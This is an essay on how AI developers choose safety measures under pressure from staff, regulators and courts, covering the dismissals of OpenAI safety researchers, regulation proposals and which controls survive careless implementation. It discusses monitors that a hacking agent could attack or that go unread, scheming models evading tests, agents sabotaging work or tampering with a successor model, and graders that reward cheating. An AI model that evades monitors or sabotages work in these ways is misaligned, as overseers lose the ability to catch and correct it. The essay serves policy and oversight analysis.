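Ranking measures by the risk they remove per unit of cost makes sense for a developer that wants to reduce risk. But developers also adopt safety measures because regulators, the public or their own staff press them to. If those people worry about a different risk, or can't tell a good measure from a bad one, the developer will buy whatever satisfies them most cheaply. For example, a developer that faces complaints about offensive chatbot answers may spend its whole safety budget on filtering them and leave its internal agents unmonitored.

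### Trading safety for approval

In his August 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris gives several examples of how a developer may choose the wrong measures. When a company responds to criticism from employees who haven't thought much about AI risk, it chooses the measures that calm them with the least loss of usefulness. Experts can try to direct the criticism at something more important, but that is a clumsy way to influence a company.

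Outside assessors have to defend their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can justify, and the company improves those things. For example, it is easier to explain how many tests a model passed than how likely a scheming model would be to evade them. Laws can also require the wrong measures, because legislators have to pick them in advance and favor ones that outsiders can verify, and company lobbyists may change the text before it passes.

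A legal limit on total risk would avoid these problems, because the company could look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Shlegeris doesn't expect such a law to work. He thinks companies will create roughly a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI takeover per year, and that if a government believed this, it would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company showed that it was under a legal limit, he would suspect that its risk assessment was wrong.

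### Political feasibility

Shlegeris suggests that people who want a reluctant company to be safer should rate measures by political feasibility, meaning how much of their own resources they must use to get the company to adopt each one. Lost usefulness affects this, but other things may matter more, such as how easy the request is to understand, which groups happen to like it, and whether anyone can verify that the company complied.

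He also favors measures that still work when the company isn't sincerely trying. Both considerations fit into a rough formula:

value of a campaign = a × q × R / E

R is the risk the measure removes if the company carries it out well, q is the share of that reduction that remains if the company carries it out carelessly, a is the chance that the campaign succeeds, and E is the effort the campaign takes. The numbers in the table are invented, and E is the same for every campaign.

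| Measure | Risk removed if done well | Share left if done carelessly | Chance of success | Expected risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the graders that reward cheating | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Monitor internal agents, with outside audits | 20% | 60% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Publish a safety framework | 2% | 50% | 90% | 0.9% |

Monitoring is the better measure to request from this company, although it is neither the most effective nor the easiest to win. The grader repairs would come first if the company shared the campaigners' worries.

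Shlegeris has become less attached to the idea that a few insiders with cheap techniques will do much of the work of making AI safer. He still considers it reasonably likely that they will be an important source of safety, but he now puts relatively more weight on pressing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He worries that years of taking the companies' point of view biased him toward looking for the best uses of weak influence rather than for ways to change what companies do.

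A comment under his essay adds a technical reason for doubt, which is that monitors are software that a skilled hacking agent could attack. Companies also often test models with some safeguards removed, give them explicit targets to attack, and watch them less closely during those tests. Better hacking could therefore wipe out much of the benefit of cheap monitoring.

### Objections to relying on insiders

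In 2025, Shlegeris published a scenario about ten worried employees at a careless company. The most practical of several objections was that almost any useful measure affects other people's work. Engineers on a large production system move on once something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Defenders of the scenario replied that this objection reflects experience at Google, whose systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would mostly work on the company's internal use of AI. The critics made an exception for overnight log review, which the ten could combine with analyses the company wanted anyway.

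The team of ten may also not hear that a new training run has started or that another team's agents have gained new permissions, because nobody thinks to tell them. One critic considered this normal in any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people, and expected most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI to recognize it. Since nobody is hiding things on purpose, the team can find out a lot by asking, but if each member spends a day a week doing so, the team loses a fifth of its time. METR's finding that OpenAI's monitoring missed some internal agents suggests that even a system with management's full support can lack information it needs.

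The company might also get rid of the ten, or avoid hiring people like them. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months before August 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how such teams tend to disappear. Executives lose interest, the company gradually cuts the team's funding, and some of its members speak out. The company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is everyone's responsibility.

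A company can lose its safety staff without dismissing anyone. Someone who had talked with many safety researchers after they left AI companies said that most had not been forced out or resigned in protest, but had found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. This person usually advises people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, so the size of the team depends partly on whether worried people choose to stay. Others remembered the departures differently, and counted about six people who publicly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left.

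Finally, the ten may have much less influence than Shlegeris assumed, and perhaps a tenth of the compute. Ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little. Even a defender of the scenario agreed that some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than is usual in the field.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell why safety staff leave. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, during which Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

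OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

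In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about Astra's design to the press and say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still developing its rules during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

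Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

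The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI had good reason to enforce, or OpenAI may have enforced it selectively because their work had become inconvenient. The case most discourages work that requires contact with outsiders, such as independent audits and joint limits on unreadable model designs. Employees can do that work safely only if the company makes clear what they may share, which is why the three researchers asked OpenAI for written rules. A team that reads logs at night shares nothing outside the company, but its members may still become afraid to report what they find.

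Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Research that a careless leader can adopt

People outside a careless company can make its few safety staff more effective by publishing methods they can use. Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AIs are free to download, and a team can test inoculation lines for about $100 of compute. OpenAI's method of rewarding good traits looks more promising but is harder to copy. The easiest measures to adopt from published research are therefore simple ones that come with their data and code, and some of these are effective. But staff must still spend time on a probe or monitor every time the company replaces its model.

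Evidence of danger is harder to pass from one company to another than methods are. A careless company may dismiss a finding about another company's model, and it may stop its staff from publishing a finding about its own model. Outsiders could instead publish a ready-made test that the ten can run on their company's model in a day.

Amodei argues that competition for talent also spreads good practice. When candidates join Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It favors practices that candidates have heard of. Few people would choose an employer because it checks that graders can't see the chain of thought, although that check is one of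 the better measures to buy.

### What employees can bargain for

Valued employees can also bargain with their own company. Suppose losing 40 researchers would set the company back as much as losing 2 percent of its compute. If those 40 threaten to leave and management believes them, the company should be willing to accept measures that would set it back by up to about that much. Shlegeris considers this the most efficient kind of pressure as long as the employees understand the risk, because they can choose the measures themselves and see whether the company carries them out.

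In the largest collective effort so far, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories included 394 people at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues, as well as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They made no threats and asked their employers for nothing. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

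A group that large can agree only on a broad request, so it favors measures such as tools for verifying an international agreement. Those tools would not stop an agent from sabotaging an experiment this year, but they address one of the main reasons safety budgets are small, which is that a company acting alone may lose ground to its rivals.

Smaller groups could make more specific demands, and some staff seem willing to. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If ten of these employees demanded complete monitoring of internal agents, they could check the next week whether they had got it.

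### Lawsuits

Legal action, such as California's suit against OpenAI, can make a company pay for harm, which gives it a reason to prevent more. The incentive is often too weak. Suppose a blocking check costs $10 million a year and prevents a 10 percent chance of $200 million in damage. It prevents $20 million of expected damage, so it is worth having. But if the company expects courts to make it pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes, the check saves the company only $5 million, and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

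Liability encourages developers to prevent harms that have an identifiable victim. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, that company can sue, so the threat of a lawsuit should encourage developers to isolate agents from the internet and review risky actions before allowing them. Both measures are effective against break-ins. But if an agent tampers with its developer's next model, which is the danger the AI Futures Project ranks first, there is no victim who could sue until much later.

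The threat of a lawsuit might even discourage monitoring. A log showing that managers knew about misbehavior could help a plaintiff, so the company's lawyers may prefer to keep fewer records. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that find and report their own incidents promptly.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Amodei wants legislation to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limits include his waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much stronger models. Anthropic had already published a more detailed plan, which The Decoder summarizes. Companies would release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial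 ties to them. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen). The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of Anthropic's roughly $40 billion in annual compute spending, but half the budget of a startup that spends $40 million.

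A law could avoid most of that burden by exempting companies below a certain size. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones anyone can download and alter. The exemption is easier to defend for misalignment, where the most capable models matter most, than for misuse.

Other critics object to who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI's proposals have a related weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology found that they describe in detail how federal rules should override state ones, but give much less detail on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who should assess it.

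Legislation along Amodei's lines would favor reports, tests and waiting periods, because officials can check whether a company has completed them. A company that doesn't care about safety could write a long risk report without becoming any safer. Evaluators inside the company are the most valuable part of the plan, since they could see which agents the monitor covers and what the graders read. They would need protection from dismissal, or they would be in the same position as worried employees.

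None of this is law yet. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) describes the resistance that the industry's warnings met in Washington in September, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen). In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety asked companies to immediately set up a shared framework for pacing.

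### What still works when a company is careless

Measures chosen under outside pressure have to survive poor implementation, and somebody outside has to be able to tell whether they work.

| Measure | If the company is careless | What an outsider with access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what agents can reach | They hold until someone loosens them | Try forbidden actions |
| Monitoring of agents | It flags cases that nobody reads | Plant simulated sabotage and time the response |
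| Activation probes | They stop working properly when the model changes | Send disguised harmful requests |
| Readable reasoning | One badly designed reward can spoil it | Search the graders' inputs for reasoning |
| Eval gates | Managers explain failures away | Repeat the tests and compare the decision with the rule |
| Training-time methods | A few bad examples can undo them | Test behavior, though a good score has several explanations |

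Access limits are the most robust measure because they work even when nobody is watching. They also annoy engineers whose agents run into them, so a company with no interest in safety will tend to relax the limits. An outsider who tries forbidden actions every month would notice the change.

Shlegeris likes AI control partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment. An auditor can have people or another model play a saboteur and count how often the company stops them, without knowing the goals of the company's own model. If the company's true rate of stopping sabotage is 80 percent, a test with 50 attempts has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is precise enough to expose a system that barely works.

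The auditor has to test the whole process. If the monitor in the earlier example flags 90 percent of sabotage attempts but staff open only a tenth of the alerts, the company stops about 7 percent. An audit of the monitor alone would still report 90 percent. The auditor should also stage the test attempts without warning, or the company could have people reading alerts only during the week of the audit.

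### Whether cheap measures provide cover

A company with monitors, probes and a safety team can look responsible while it races as fast as before. Cheap measures may therefore do harm by making regulators, employees and the public less inclined to demand expensive ones. Shlegeris worries that a company's wish to appear safe could lead to "safety theater". In reply to his 2025 essay, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many policies safety people had pushed for were mostly for show, including some the employee had supported.

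The size of this harm depends on what the measures achieve. Suppose a bigger change, such as a long pause, would remove 60 percent of the risk, and a package of cheap measures removes 20 percent. Even if adopting the cheap package made the bigger change impossible, it would do net harm only if the bigger change would otherwise have had more than a one in three chance of happening:

20% / 60% ≈ 33%

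The threshold is about 3 percent for a package that removes only 2 percent. The objection is therefore serious for measures that are mostly for show but much weaker for ones that work.

Cheap measures can also make a bigger change more likely. Monitoring produces evidence about the company's own models, and such evidence has influenced leaders before. Altman told interviewers that he had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced in the preceding months that investing in risk prevention was not enough unless companies also slowed down. Anthropic's existing safety work evidently did not make him complacent, though he may be unusual among chief executives.

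The ten worried employees can make cheap measures less useful as cover by always reporting what those measures leave out. If their budget lets them monitor 7.5 percent of the agents' work, they should put that number at the top of every report to management, so that nobody can honestly tell a regulator that the company monitors its agents without saying how much of their work it monitors.
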